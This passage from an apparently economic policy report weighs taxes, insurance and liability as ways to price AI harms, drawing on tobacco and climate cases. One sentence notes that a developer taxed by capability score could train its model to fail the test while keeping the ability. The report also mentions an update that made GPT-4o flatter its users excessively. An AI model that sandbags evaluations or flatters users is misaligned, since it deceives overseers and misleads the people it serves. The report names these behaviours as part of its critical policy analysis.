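Liability also works poorly when the harm is very large, even if the developer's beliefs about the risk are accurate. A company with $20 billion of assets cannot pay for a $1 trillion disaster, and the worst disasters might leave no court to collect anything. If the chance of a $1 trillion disaster is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company expects to lose only 1% of its $20 billion. That is $200 million, or 2% of the expected harm. If its managers also believe that the chance is 1 in 10,000, they expect to lose $2 million, one five-thousandth of the regulator's $10 billion figure.

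Guerreiro and colleagues examine this problem by capping a developer's payments at its sales revenue. Liability then fails even when everyone agrees about the risk. A tax charged in advance still leads to the right decision on wider release, but again not to the right test size. Two-stage approval still works. Gans also caps payments, but his cap always covers at least half of the harm, so his preference for liability gives little support to relying on it for a $1 trillion disaster.

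The limit on developers' assets matters much less for fraud. The AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 totaled less than $1 billion, which the largest developers could afford. The difficulty with fraud is proving which company's model a scammer used and whether it caused the loss.

The government collects an advance tax while the company is solvent, but officials have to choose the probability of harm first and may set the tax badly. If the government waits until the harm occurs, the company may be insolvent and escape most of the charge.

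### Could insurers supply the price?

Compulsory insurance might combine a charge in advance with compensation after harm occurs. The developer would pay a premium, and an insurer with enough capital could cover harm that would bankrupt the developer. Because the insurer loses money if the premium is too low, it has a reason to study the developer's safeguards and charge careful firms less. Guerreiro and colleagues include compulsory insurance among the policies that work better than liability when firms cannot pay in full.

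A premium would also give regulators evidence about the probability of a disaster. Suppose an insurer charges $1.5 million a year for a policy that pays $100 million after an AI disaster. If the insurer expects to at least break even, it must think the chance of a full payout is no more than 1.5%. A regulator could apply that probability to a loss much larger than the policy covers.

But insurers are withdrawing from AI rather than pricing its risks. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2025 *Financial Times* report that major insurers were trying to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. An insurer excludes a risk when it does not want to cover it at a price customers would pay. Exclusions therefore don't measure the size of the risk, since an insurer may refuse a small risk that it has no data to estimate.

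Insurers have good reason to be wary of AI even if the average loss is modest, because one flaw could cause many claims at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, as with house fires in different cities, the insurer expects about ten a year and will almost never face more than 20. If the companies all use the same AI model and one flaw would affect them all, the insurer usually pays nothing but has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. The expected cost is $100 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer has to keep far more capital in reserve and will charge for it, so the premium would overstate the expected harm.

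A premium can also understate the harm, because an insurer prices only what its customer might legally owe. If fraud victims cannot prove which model the scammer used, no developer's premium will include their losses. Nuclear power is a partial precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American operators buy private insurance for a first layer of damage and share a further layer among themselves, and the law caps their liability beyond that. Their premiums therefore give some information about the chance of an accident but much less about the worst accidents. A similar scheme for AI could produce usable prices for ordinary claims long before it produced a trusted price for a catastrophe.

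### Rewarding a safer model

However a government sets the rate, a tax encourages safer design only if developers pay less tax on safer products. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released the model Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. A tax on tokens, electricity or revenue would have been the same for both versions, or even lower for the more capable one if it did the same work with less computing.

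A government could tax the test score instead. At $1 million a point, Moonshot would have saved $9.5 million. But nobody knows how much damage each extra point causes. The earlier Kimi model had scored only 33%, so the new one was still far more capable. The last few points may matter very little to a criminal who already has enough help. Companies also use the same skills to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, so a lower score has drawbacks too. A developer taxed by the point would also have a reason to train its model to fail the test while keeping the ability.

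The score at release may not last either. Moonshot made the model's weights public in November 2026 (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with them can train the model further, including on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. A tax on Moonshot would not reflect that change. Nobody can recall the copies, so the regulator could no longer use the second stage of Guerreiro and colleagues' policy. In their model, when a release is irreversible, the regulator decides only once, beforehand, whether to allow it.

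## How did tobacco cases turn health statistics into company payments?

In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The states had sued to recover what they spent on treating sick smokers, an amount their experts estimated from health statistics. No court ruled on those estimates. The two sides negotiated the total and tied the payments to future cigarette sales, so the settlement works much like a cigarette tax.

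### Why individual smokers lost

Smokers had been suing tobacco companies since 1954. According to Justia's *Tobacco Lawsuits Alleging Product Defects*, the companies won the early cases by arguing that the link between smoking and cancer was too indirect to prove causation, and that smokers had chosen to take the risk. The second argument became stronger once every pack carried a health warning. The companies also made suing them very expensive. *The Tobacco Deal* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1998) describes how they refused to settle and spent millions on winning each case, which discouraged the next plaintiff. *Tobacco Medicaid Litigation* (Levy, 1997) reported that no smoker had collected a dollar in 40 years.

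Smokers did better at trial once a court had settled the questions their cases shared. The U.S. Surgeon General's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation* describes a Florida class action in which one jury decided in 1999 that cigarettes are addictive and cause 20 diseases, and that the companies had concealed the dangers. The state's supreme court later broke up the class and threw out $145 billion in punitive damages, but it let each smoker rely on the jury's findings. Smokers then won 71 of the 105 trials held between 2009 and 2013.

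The states instead sued over their own spending on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and argued that taxpayers had never chosen the risk. A 1994 Florida law made such suits much easier. It let the state prove its losses with statistics about a whole group of patients instead of proving the cause of each illness, and it barred the companies from arguing that smokers had accepted the risk. It also let courts divide the damages by market share, whatever brands the patients had smoked.

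### From extra risk to a share of cases

The statistic behind such claims is the attributable fraction, which is the share of cases of a harm in a population that would not have occurred without a given cause. Let p be the share of people exposed to the cause, and let RR, the relative risk, be their risk divided by the risk of people who were not exposed. Then:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) ÷ [1 + p(RR − 1)]

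Suppose 25% of a town's 10,000 adults smoke, and smoking triples the risk of a disease from 1% to 3%. The 7,500 non-smokers have 75 cases and the 2,500 smokers also have 75. If nobody had smoked, the smokers would have had 25 cases, so smoking caused 50 of the 150, or one third. The formula gives the same answer, since 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1/3.

Nobody can tell which 50 of the 75 sick smokers would have stayed healthy if they hadn't smoked. That is a problem for a smoker who has to prove what caused his own illness, but not for a state that paid for all 150 cases and needs to know only how many of them smoking caused.

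The formula works only if smokers and non-smokers are otherwise alike. If the town's smokers also drink more, and the drinking alone would have raised their risk to 1.5%, they would have had 37.5 cases without smoking. Smoking then accounts for their other 37.5 cases, so the fraction of all 150 cases due to smoking falls from a third to a quarter.

### From a share of cases to a dollar claim

The simplest way to get a dollar figure is to multiply the medical bill by the fraction. If the state in the example spent $300 million on the disease, it would claim $100 million.

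In practice, experts often worked directly with spending. Cutler, Gruber and colleagues, who wrote *The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement* (2000), had been expert witnesses for Massachusetts. For most adult care, they compared how much treatment current, former and lifelong non-smokers used, after allowing for other differences. For nursing homes and underweight babies, they used published relative risks of diseases. They attributed about 7% of the state's adult Medicaid spending from 1992 to 1998 to smoking. The Minnesota Daily reported that Minnesota claimed $1.3 billion, or 7% of its adult care costs over 18 years. The insurer Blue Cross, which sued alongside the state, claimed $460 million, or 15% of its payments for adults.

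The industry's experts disputed what the totals included. Minnesota Daily's *Defendants seek to introduce state's tobacco-related investments in trial* reports that the statistician William Wecker told the jury that the Minnesota model had charged the companies for smokers' haemorrhoids, schizophrenia and broken bones. He also objected to using national surveys to estimate the costs of Minnesota's own Medicaid patients. The first objection is sound in principle, because a comparison of total spending includes the effects of every difference between smokers and other people that the model fails to adjust for. But a list of accepted diseases can also leave out real effects, such as hip fractures, which the Surgeon General added to the official list of harms from smoking only in 2004.

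The choice of method greatly changed the estimated cost of smoking. The Congressional Research Service's *The Proposed Tobacco Settlement* (1999) compares two estimates of what smoking cost Medicaid nationwide in 1993. Overlapping teams used the same data, but their first estimate was about $5 billion and their second was $12.9 billion.

The tobacco companies were liable only for the results of misconduct, such as hiding what they knew, so even a perfect estimate of the total cost of smoking would not have been enough to determine what they owed. Viscusi and Hersch (2009), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, point out that the states charged the companies for all smoking, as if nobody would have smoked had the companies behaved honestly. If honest companies would have sold 80% as many cigarettes, and medical costs rise in proportion to sales, Minnesota's $1.3 billion claim falls to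 $260 million. A corrective tax doesn't require separating out the harm caused by misconduct, because it charges for harm whether or not the firm did anything wrong.

### The Master Settlement Agreement

Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately in 1997 and 1998 for a total of $36.8 billion. The other 46 states then signed the Master Settlement Agreement with Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds (RJR), Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. Together the deals came to about $243 billion over 25 years, though much of it was due far in the future. Cutler and colleagues estimate that the 46 states' payments up to 2025 were worth about $105 billion in 1999.

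The main annual payment began at $4.5 billion in 2000, rose to $9 billion in 2018 and has no end date. Each year's payment rises with inflation, by at least 3%, and falls by 98% of the percentage drop in cigarette sales since 1997. Heidi Heitkamp, North Dakota's attorney general and one of the negotiators, told the North Dakota Legislature that Philip Morris expected the industry to lose 30% of its market within ten years. A drop of that size would cut a $9 billion payment by 29.4%, to about $6.4 billion before inflation. The companies divide each year's payment according to their current market shares.

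These two rules make the payment work like a tax, because each additional pack a company sells raises what it owes that year. Viscusi and Hersch calculate that the agreement amounts to 33 cents a pack, or 40 cents with the four separate settlements. The companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack immediately after signing. A fixed penalty for past conduct, such as $1 billion owed regardless of sales, would have given a company no new reason to raise its price, and in a competitive market a company that did so would have lost customers.

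Bulow and Klemperer show why both sides preferred the tax by analysing a 1997 national deal that failed in Congress but became the model for the 1998 agreement. Its tax would have added 62 cents to a pack that cost about $2. Based on earlier studies of how smokers respond to prices, sales would have fallen by about 12%. The companies earned about 33 cents on each pack, so they would have lost about $1 billion a year in profit, while governments collected about $13 billion. Smokers would have paid nearly all of the tax, so the projected $358.5 billion in taxes would have cost the companies only about as much as the deal's $10 billion in lump-sum damages.

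The agreement had obvious faults as a corrective tax. Companies that had never sold a cigarette before 1998 had to pay equivalent amounts into a fund, and Viscusi and Hersch note that even a safe cigarette would incur the charge. The rate is the same however much tar or nicotine a cigarette contains, so a company can't lower its payments by making a less harmful one. Bulow and Klemperer would have preferred a tax based on both substances, although they warn that the official testing machines may have understated how much smokers inhaled.

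The deal also weakened competition. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), the large companies were able to raise prices by about 20 cents a pack more than the settlement and new taxes cost them. If an ordinary tax had raised prices by the same total amount, the government would have collected that extra money.

States soon came to depend on the companies' survival. By 2005, states had raised $16 billion from investors by selling the right to future settlement payments. In 2003, an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict for smokers. The price of the states' tobacco bonds fell by 20% because the company might not have been able to pay. The states spent only about 3.5% of the settlement money on tobacco control.

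### Did the damage estimates determine the amounts?

The estimates gave the states a plausible claim, but bargaining determined what they received. Mississippi settled for more than it had asked for in court. New York had 15.2% of the 46 states' smoking-related medical costs and California had 8.6%, yet each received 13.0% of the settlement money. Washington, whose attorney general led the negotiations, received about 40% more than its share of the costs. Alabama received slightly more than its share without suing.

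Viscusi and Hersch found that, across the 46 states, a state's share of the medical costs was still strongly related to its share of the payments, though less than one for one. Cutler and colleagues found that Massachusetts's payments in the first years about equalled what smoking was costing its Medicaid programme. But the states had claimed the federal government's share of Medicaid costs as well as their own and were allowed to keep it, so payments that roughly matched the total costs exceeded the states' own losses.

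The proposed division of damages among companies had even less to do with harm. Under the failed 1998 bill in Congress, Philip Morris would have paid 68% of the lump-sum damages, although it had sold only 23% of the tobacco since 1950. RJR had sold 31% and would have paid 7%. Bulow and Klemperer explain that the payments were based on the companies' stock-market values, so RJR would have owed less partly because it had borrowed heavily.

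The companies agreed to pay because they feared bankruptcy. In early 1997 investors valued RJR's American cigarette business at about $1 billion, less than a year's profit, because they expected lawsuits to take the rest of its value. A paralegal had stolen some 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's documents, which indicated that companies had hidden information about the health effects of smoking. Liggett, the smallest of the five main companies, settled early and handed over more documents. These documents improved the states' chances of winning but not the accuracy of the medical cost estimates.

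### Canada wrote the statistics into law

In 2000, British Columbia went further than Florida with its Tobacco Damages and Health Care Costs Recovery Act. To recover its costs, the province must prove that a company breached a legal duty, that smoking can cause disease and that the company's type of product was on sale there at the time. The court then presumes that people would not have smoked without the breach and that smoking made some of them ill. The province can use population data to prove the total cost without identifying individual patients, and each company owes its market share of that total. The companies can try to show that the total should be lower.

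The presumption about misconduct addressed the gap that Viscusi and Hersch found in the American claims by making the companies prove how many people would have smoked even without the misconduct. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law in 2005, and other provinces passed similar laws.

No court used the method to calculate a final bill. Imperial Tobacco Canada, JTI-Macdonald, and Rothmans, Benson & Hedges sought protection from their creditors in 2019, after losing a class action by Quebec smokers. The provinces and the smokers negotiated over what the companies could pay. On 6 March 2025 an Ontario court approved a settlement of C$32.5 billion. Bennett Jones, a law firm that acted for nine of the governments, calls it the largest of its kind in the country's history in *Landmark $32.5 Billion Resolution of Tobacco Litigation Approved by Ontario Court*. CHCH's *Ontario court approves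 $32B tobacco settlement* reports that more than C$24 billion will go to provinces and territories over about two decades and more than C$4 billion to the Quebec smokers. Another C$1 billion will fund a foundation for people the plan does not otherwise compensate.

Ontario alone had claimed C$330 billion, ten times the whole settlement. Insolvency Insider Canada explains that the judge could only approve or reject the plans, so he could not replace the agreed sum with an estimate of the damage.

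The Canadian companies pay from the cash they held and then from a percentage of their later profits. These payments act less like a cigarette tax than the American ones do, because a percentage of profit gives a company little reason to sell fewer cigarettes. British Columbia's law shows that a legislature can let a government sue without proving that smoking caused any particular person's illness, but the amount the government collects still depends on what the companies can pay.

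### Do smokers cost other people money?

The states sued over one programme's spending, whereas a corrective tax has to count every effect on other people, including any that save money. Smokers tend to die earlier, so they draw less in pensions and spend less time in nursing homes. Manning and Keeler (1989) concluded that smokers "probably pay their way" at the cigarette taxes of the time, while drinkers covered only about half of what they cost others.

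Viscusi (1995), in *Cigarette Taxation and the Social Consequences of Smoking*, found that the savings exceeded the costs. His estimates, in 1995 dollars at a 3% discount rate, are:

| Effect on other people | Cost per pack |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $0.58 |
| Lost taxes on earnings | $0.43 |
| Life insurance | $0.14 |
| Fires and sick leave | $0.03 |
| Nursing homes | −$0.24 |
| Pensions | −$1.26 |
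| Net cost | −$0.32 |

The estimated net external cost of smoking is sensitive to the discount rate because most of the savings come after most of the costs. The Congressional Research Service reports that an updated version of Manning's estimate gives a net cost of 33 cents a pack at a 5% rate, when taxes were about 50 cents. The discount rate changes the size of the estimated damage from carbon, but for cigarettes it also helps determine whether there is any net external cost to tax.

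Mississippi told its court that counting these savings was "akin to robbing the graves" of its dead smokers. A court could reasonably refuse to reward a wrongdoer because its victims died early. But a corrective tax is meant to reflect what smoking costs, not to punish anyone. Economists who count the pension savings do not regard early death as a benefit to society, because they separately record the smoker's lost years as a cost to the smoker. That cost is far larger than any figure in the table.

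*The Price of Smoking*, a 2004 book by Frank Sloan and colleagues, estimated the full lifetime cost of smoking at almost $40 a pack. About $33 of this fell on smokers, $5.44 on their families and $1.44 on everyone else. The external cost is therefore $1.44 or $6.88 a pack, depending on whether one counts the smoker's family as outsiders. Viscusi considered the cost of second-hand smoke highly uncertain but potentially substantial, though not enough to push the external cost above existing taxes, while the Congressional Research Service thought it very small.

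Based on external costs alone, the right tax could be anything from zero to a few dollars a pack. Justifying a much higher tax requires evidence that smokers harm themselves by mistake, which would make part of the $33 an internality. If smokers overlook a tenth of that $33, the tax should rise by $3.30, more than twice Sloan's estimate of the cost to people outside the family. Bulow and Klemperer cite two legal scholars, Hanson and Logue, who argued for $7 or more a pack on these grounds.

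Cutler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the settlement's effects in Massachusetts. They expected the higher prices and an anti-smoking campaign to save the state's Medicaid programme only about $0.1 billion by 2025, but to give residents longer lives worth perhaps $60 billion. They reject the argument that the lost pleasure of smoking offsets this gain, because it assumes that smokers weighed the risks correctly, when many start young, misjudge how addictive smoking is and later regret it. They add that even if the argument were partly right and the health gains were cut by 60%, about $24 billion would remain.

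Governments could therefore defend cigarette taxes without agreeing on the external cost. Manning and Keeler themselves thought a government might want higher taxes to keep adolescents from smoking.

### What AI lacks by comparison

The tobacco experts could rely on decades of cohort studies, in which researchers follow exposed and unexposed people to see who falls ill. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill began recruiting British doctors in 1951, and the study followed the men among them for 50 years. Such a study would be hard to repeat for AI. Developers replace their models within months, so the results of a ten-year study would apply to products that nobody uses any more. An unexposed group would also be hard to find, because a person who has never opened a chatbot may still lose a job to one or believe a neighbour who saw a fake video.

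Lung cancer also has an unusually strong link to one cause. Smokers are roughly 15 to 30 times as likely as non-smokers to get it, so estimates of the attributable fraction are unlikely to be far off. AI is more likely to cause a small increase in something already common, such as unemployment or false beliefs. The table shows how much more precise the evidence has to be when the increase is small, again assuming that 25% of people are exposed.

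| Relative risk | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|
| 20 | 83% |
| 15 | 78% |
| 1.10 | 2.4% |
| 1.05 | 1.2% |

Researchers who estimate a relative risk of 20 when it is really 15 overstate the attributable fraction by only about 6%, but estimating 1.10 when it is really 1.05 doubles the fraction. An error as small as the second could easily come from a rise in interest rates that hit occupations exposed to AI slightly harder than others.

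Deaths from data centres' air pollution are an exception. The relative risks are small here too, but researchers can take them from long cohort studies of people breathing the same kind of particles from any source. This is one reason Muller could put a dollar figure on the harm from AI's electricity use.

Cigarettes are also fairly uniform. Brands differ in tar and nicotine, but a state could count packs and assume that each did roughly similar harm, so market share is a tolerable way to divide the payments among companies. A thousand tokens of AI output may be a recipe or part of a fraud, so AI companies' shares of tokens sold could be very different from their shares of the harm.

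The missing internal documents may be the easiest gap to close. Under its 1998 settlement, Minnesota had the tobacco companies' files put online, where later plaintiffs could use them at little cost. AI developers' logs may be more useful for measurement than those files, because they can record what a model produced, when, and for which account. Tobacco experts had to rely on surveys of whether people smoked. If a court ordered developers to disclose their logs, with protection for users' privacy, it could learn much more about exposure than any tobacco court did. It would still need other evidence of what happened to the people exposed.

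## How much of a harm can be assigned to one AI firm?

In the tobacco cases, the states could count each company's cigarettes. But several companies may contribute to a single AI-written scam, and each can say, sometimes truthfully, that another was better placed to stop it. A government that wants to make one of them pay first needs evidence that the firm was involved, and then has to work out how much of the loss it caused.

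### Who stands behind one output?

Suppose a swindler uses an online writing tool to write adverts for a fake investment fund, posts them on a social platform and takes $10 million from people who believe them. A developer built the underlying model, a second company fine-tuned it for advertising by training it further on the company's own examples, and a third runs the writing tool.

| Actor | What it can observe | What it can change |
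|---|---|---|
| Chip and cloud supplier | Who rents the computers and how hard they run | Whether to keep the customer |
| Developer | Requests that reach its own servers | Training, refusals, who gets access |
| Fine-tuner | Its own training data and tests | How the model behaves in one field, including its safeguards |
| Deployer | Its users' accounts, requests and payments | Who may use the tool and for what |
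| Platform | Who posts an advert, who sees it, who complains | Whether the advert appears |
| User | The purpose of the adverts | Whether to commit the fraud |

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) borrows the term "accountability horizon" to describe how little companies see of the chain beyond the firms they have contracts with. Technical skill and knowledge of the setting where the harm occurs also tend to be in different firms. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), deployers adapt the model for that setting but are often smaller and less technically capable than developers.

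The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a company takes on a provider's duties under the Act if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that American liability law should similarly shift some of a developer's liability to a customer who removes a model's safeguards.

Faivre and Cen list developers, deployers and data-centre owners as possible taxpayers. If the only aim is to reduce how much people use AI, the choice may hardly matter, because firms pass the tax along the supply chain in their prices. The choice matters a great deal if the tax is also meant to make firms take more care. Taxing the developer for every request raises the price equally for all deployers, so a deployer that screens out swindlers pays as much per request as one that doesn't. The developer could offer a discount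 for screening, but it would have to check that the screening happens, which it may not be able to do.

### Two ways to lose $10 million

A firm's marginal contribution to a loss is the part that would not have happened without the firm, if everyone else had behaved as they did. Courts apply much the same idea when they ask whether an injury would have occurred "but for" the defendant's actions.

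Suppose two models could have written the adverts equally well, and the swindler chose one of them. Without that model he would have used the other and taken the same $10 million, so each model's marginal contribution is zero. Now suppose only one model could have written the adverts and only one platform would have carried them. If either had been unavailable, there would have been no fraud, so the marginal contribution of each is the full $10 million, and the two add up to $20 million.

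A corrective charge can exceed the total harm in this way because its purpose is to make each firm take account of the harm it could prevent. If the developer could have blocked the adverts for $7 million and the platform for $8 million, either step would have been worth taking. But if they expect to split the bill at $5 million each, both would rather pay than act. If each expects to owe $10 million, a firm that thinks the other will do nothing saves money by acting. If either firm acts, the fraud is prevented and neither owes anything.

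The zero charge is harder to defend. It is right in the narrow sense that one model's refusal would have achieved nothing. But if a safeguard costs each developer $3 million, the two together could prevent a $10 million loss for $6 million, and a zero charge gives neither a reason to install it first. Once one developer has installed the safeguard, the other's marginal contribution to the harm rises to $10 million, so it will spend the $3 million. A marginal charge can therefore keep both models safe, but it can't make them safe if neither is already, whereas a rule requiring the safeguard in every model could.

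Most real cases probably fall between these two. If there is a 60% chance that another model would have served the swindler, the first model's marginal contribution is $4 million. The correction is the same as for carbon emissions that reappear outside the tax, except that r is now the share of the harm that would have happened through another supplier. To estimate r, a researcher would have to know what criminals do after one developer bans them, and that activity usually takes place on another company's system.

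The victims lost $10 million, so compensation should total $10 million, not zero or $20 million. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a method in 1953 that always divides the total exactly. Each party's share is the amount it would add to the loss if the parties arrived one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival. If either of two models could have caused the whole loss alone, the first to arrive adds $10 million and the other adds nothing. If the model and the platform are both necessary, the second to arrive adds the $10 million.

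| | Marginal contribution of each firm | Shapley share of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two models would do | $0 | $5 million |
| Model and platform both necessary | $10 million | $5 million |

The Shapley division assigns each firm $5 million in both cases, although the firms' power to prevent the loss differs completely. That makes it a poor way to set a corrective charge, even if it is a reasonable way to share a bill. The shares also depend on which parties the court includes. If the swindler is counted and all three parties were necessary, he, the model's developer and the platform each owe $3.3 million. If either of two models would have been enough, he owes $6.7 million and each developer owes $1.7 million. The court also has to decide whether to include the cloud supplier before it can calculate the shares.

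### Provider logs

All of this depends on investigators knowing which model the swindler used. The best evidence is the developer's or deployer's log. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had traced attacks on about 30 organisations to a group that had been using its model Claude. It judged that the group was backed by the Chinese state.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information investigators would need when an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, causes harm. This includes the user's requests, the agent's actions and written reasoning, the developer's documentation, and details of any outside tools the agent used. Public incident databases usually lack the sensitive parts because companies report to them voluntarily.

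Even complete records may not show what caused a harm. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. OpenAI had full access to the system, but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part".

AI firms also delete logs. OpenAI's standard policy in 2025 was to delete business customers' requests within 30 days, and some customers could arrange for it to keep none. A fraud victim may take longer than that to notice the loss. Courts can order a company to keep and disclose what remains. In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to the news organisations suing it over copyright. But a tax authority would need such access routinely, and users would have good reason to object.

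### Watermarks and provenance data

A watermark puts the evidence in the output. In a simple version for text, a secret key sorts the possible next words into two equal groups, and the model picks from the favoured group 60% of the time instead of 50%. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. A 50-word advert should contain about 30 of them instead of 25. About one in ten unmarked texts of that length would contain at least 30 by chance, so the count is weak evidence that the model wrote the advert. A 1,000-word essay should contain about 600 instead of 500, and fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts of that length would contain that many by chance.

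Watermarks are weakest for the short messages that scammers send, and a scammer can weaken them further by having another model paraphrase the text. Images and video can carry a stronger mark because they hold much more data.

A file's provenance data is an attached, signed record of the tool that made the file. The record helps only if it stays attached and someone displays it. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video carrying such a record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real.

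A tax that relied on either tool would fall only on companies that mark their output. This would give developers a reason to stop marking it, unless marking were compulsory and somebody checked.

### Incident databases and mandatory reports

Incident databases record a harm and then trace it to a company. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three of the main databases and found 9,001 separate AI incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The FBI counted more than twice as many AI-related complaints in 2025 alone. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because one incident can cover many victims, but the databases clearly include only a small share of incidents.

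A company with many recorded incidents may be dangerous or just well known. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six steps between a harm and an incident database: someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it, and the database must then pick up the report and judge that it fits. If half of all cases passed each step, fewer than 2% would reach the database. If 90% passed each one, 53% would. Shocking chatbot replies that spread on social media pass easily, but slow harms may never produce an event to report, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) notes of children who become dependent on chatbots.

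The databases are better at identifying the companies involved once an incident has been recorded. Allmendinger and colleagues had two AI models independently identify the provider and deployer in a sample of incidents. Their agreement was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even specialists can confuse the roles. One database lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited one of its AI systems as deployers.

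Companies volunteer very little information about these incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 of the incidents to the companies' filings with the US securities regulator. These filings must cover risks that matter to investors. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings had at least mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to public information, democracy and the distribution of power. Investors have less reason to ask about the losses a corrective tax is meant to address, because those losses fall on everybody else.

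Mandatory reporting should catch more incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days (*Scheming in the wild*, 2026), although the reports go to the authorities and not to the public. But a provider can report only what it learns about, and fraud victims are unlikely to contact the developer of a model they have never heard of. If each report also led to a tax bill, companies would look less hard for incidents and argue more about what counts as one.

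### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers, so the developer never sees their requests and can't log them. Users can often remove the code that adds a watermark, if the developer included one. The developer also collects no fee for these copies, so a tax on its sales or tokens would raise nothing from them.

A government could charge a cloud company that hosts the model, since the company knows who is renting its machines, but this would miss anyone with enough hardware to run the model themselves. Or the government could charge the developer once, at release, for all the harm it expects the model to do. That requires the kind of forecast that regulators find hard to make for security risks.

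Another problem with a release charge is that the developer doesn't receive most of the benefits either. Suppose a free model is worth $100 million to its users, does $30 million of harm, and brings its developer $5 million in reputation and consulting work. A $30 million charge would stop the release, and society would lose $75 million. A seller who charges for a product can recover the tax from customers who value it enough. A corrective charge on a free model would have to subtract the benefits its developer gives away, which nobody measures.

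Open models also change what other companies owe. A closed model's marginal contribution to a fraud is zero if the swindler, when refused, could download an open model that works as well. A new open model's marginal contribution is the harm it makes possible beyond what earlier open models allowed. That could be zero for a mediocre model and very large for the first one with a dangerous ability, but a flat charge per release would tax both the same amount.

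### Market share in place of proof

American courts have dealt before with harms that could not be traced to a particular company. From the 1940s to 1971, doctors prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and some of their daughters later developed cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, mostly to the same formula, and few daughters could prove decades later which brand their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let them sue makers that had together sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market unless it could show that it had not made the pills the plaintiff's mother took.

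Under this approach, a company that sold 10% of the DES pays a tenth of the damages to thousands of women, most of whose mothers never took its pills. Nearly every individual payment is therefore wrong, but the company probably caused about a tenth of the injuries, so its total bill is close to the harm it did. In 1989, New York's highest court went further, using shares of the national market and making a company pay even if it could prove that a particular mother had taken another brand.

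Courts in several other states rejected the idea, and most refused to apply it to asbestos, because asbestos products differ widely in how dangerous they are. It has worked for MTBE, a more uniform product. New Hampshire sued ExxonMobil over this petrol additive, which had contaminated groundwater and which nobody could trace to one refinery. A jury put the total damage at about $816 million and ExxonMobil's share of the state's petrol market at about 29%, so the company owed $236 million. The state's supreme court upheld the verdict in 2015.

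### Assigning heat damage to oil companies

Carbon dioxide is even more uniform than DES, and researchers can now divide the damage it does without relying on market share. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, Callahan and Mankin (2025) ran a climate model with all historical emissions and then without those of one company. They converted the difference in global temperature into increases in extreme heat in each region, and used the past relationship between extreme heat and economic growth to estimate the lost income. They found that Chevron's emissions cost the world $1.98 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion.

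This is a marginal contribution, like those of the two models and the platform, but here the separate contributions nearly add up to the combined one. The losses calculated separately for the five largest companies total $9.4 trillion, while removing all five at once gives about $9 trillion. Each percentage point of emissions since 1850 adds about $834 billion of damage, whoever emitted it. When damage rises in proportion to emissions, as it does here, allocating it by market share, marginal contribution or Shapley's method gives almost the same answer.

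Callahan and Mankin conclude that science is no longer an obstacle to such lawsuits. That seems right for the physical link between emissions and heat, but two choices remain. One is the starting date. A company responsible for 5% of emissions owes $4.2 trillion if the count begins in 1850 and $2.5 trillion if it begins in 1990, when scientists were coming to agree about warming.

The estimate also depends on what would have replaced the company. The study counts emissions from customers burning Chevron's fuel and holds the oil trade constant, so it in effect assumes that no other producer would have made up for Chevron's missing sales. If other producers would have supplied 60% of that oil, Chevron's marginal contribution falls to about $0.8 trillion. A better climate model can't resolve this difficulty, which also arises with the swindler who could have turned to a second AI model.

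Attribution is also weaker for single events. Callahan and Mankin's estimate of what Chevron's emissions cost Russia in the 2010 heatwave ranges from a gain of $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion.

### Climate cost-recovery laws in court

Vermont and New York passed laws in 2024 that let them bill fossil-fuel companies by share of emissions, without proving what harm any one company caused. Vermont tied the total to its own climate costs, which its treasurer must estimate by January 2027. New York fixed its total at $75 billion over 25 years. It would have charged companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of emissions from 2000 to 2024, except those with too little connection to the state.

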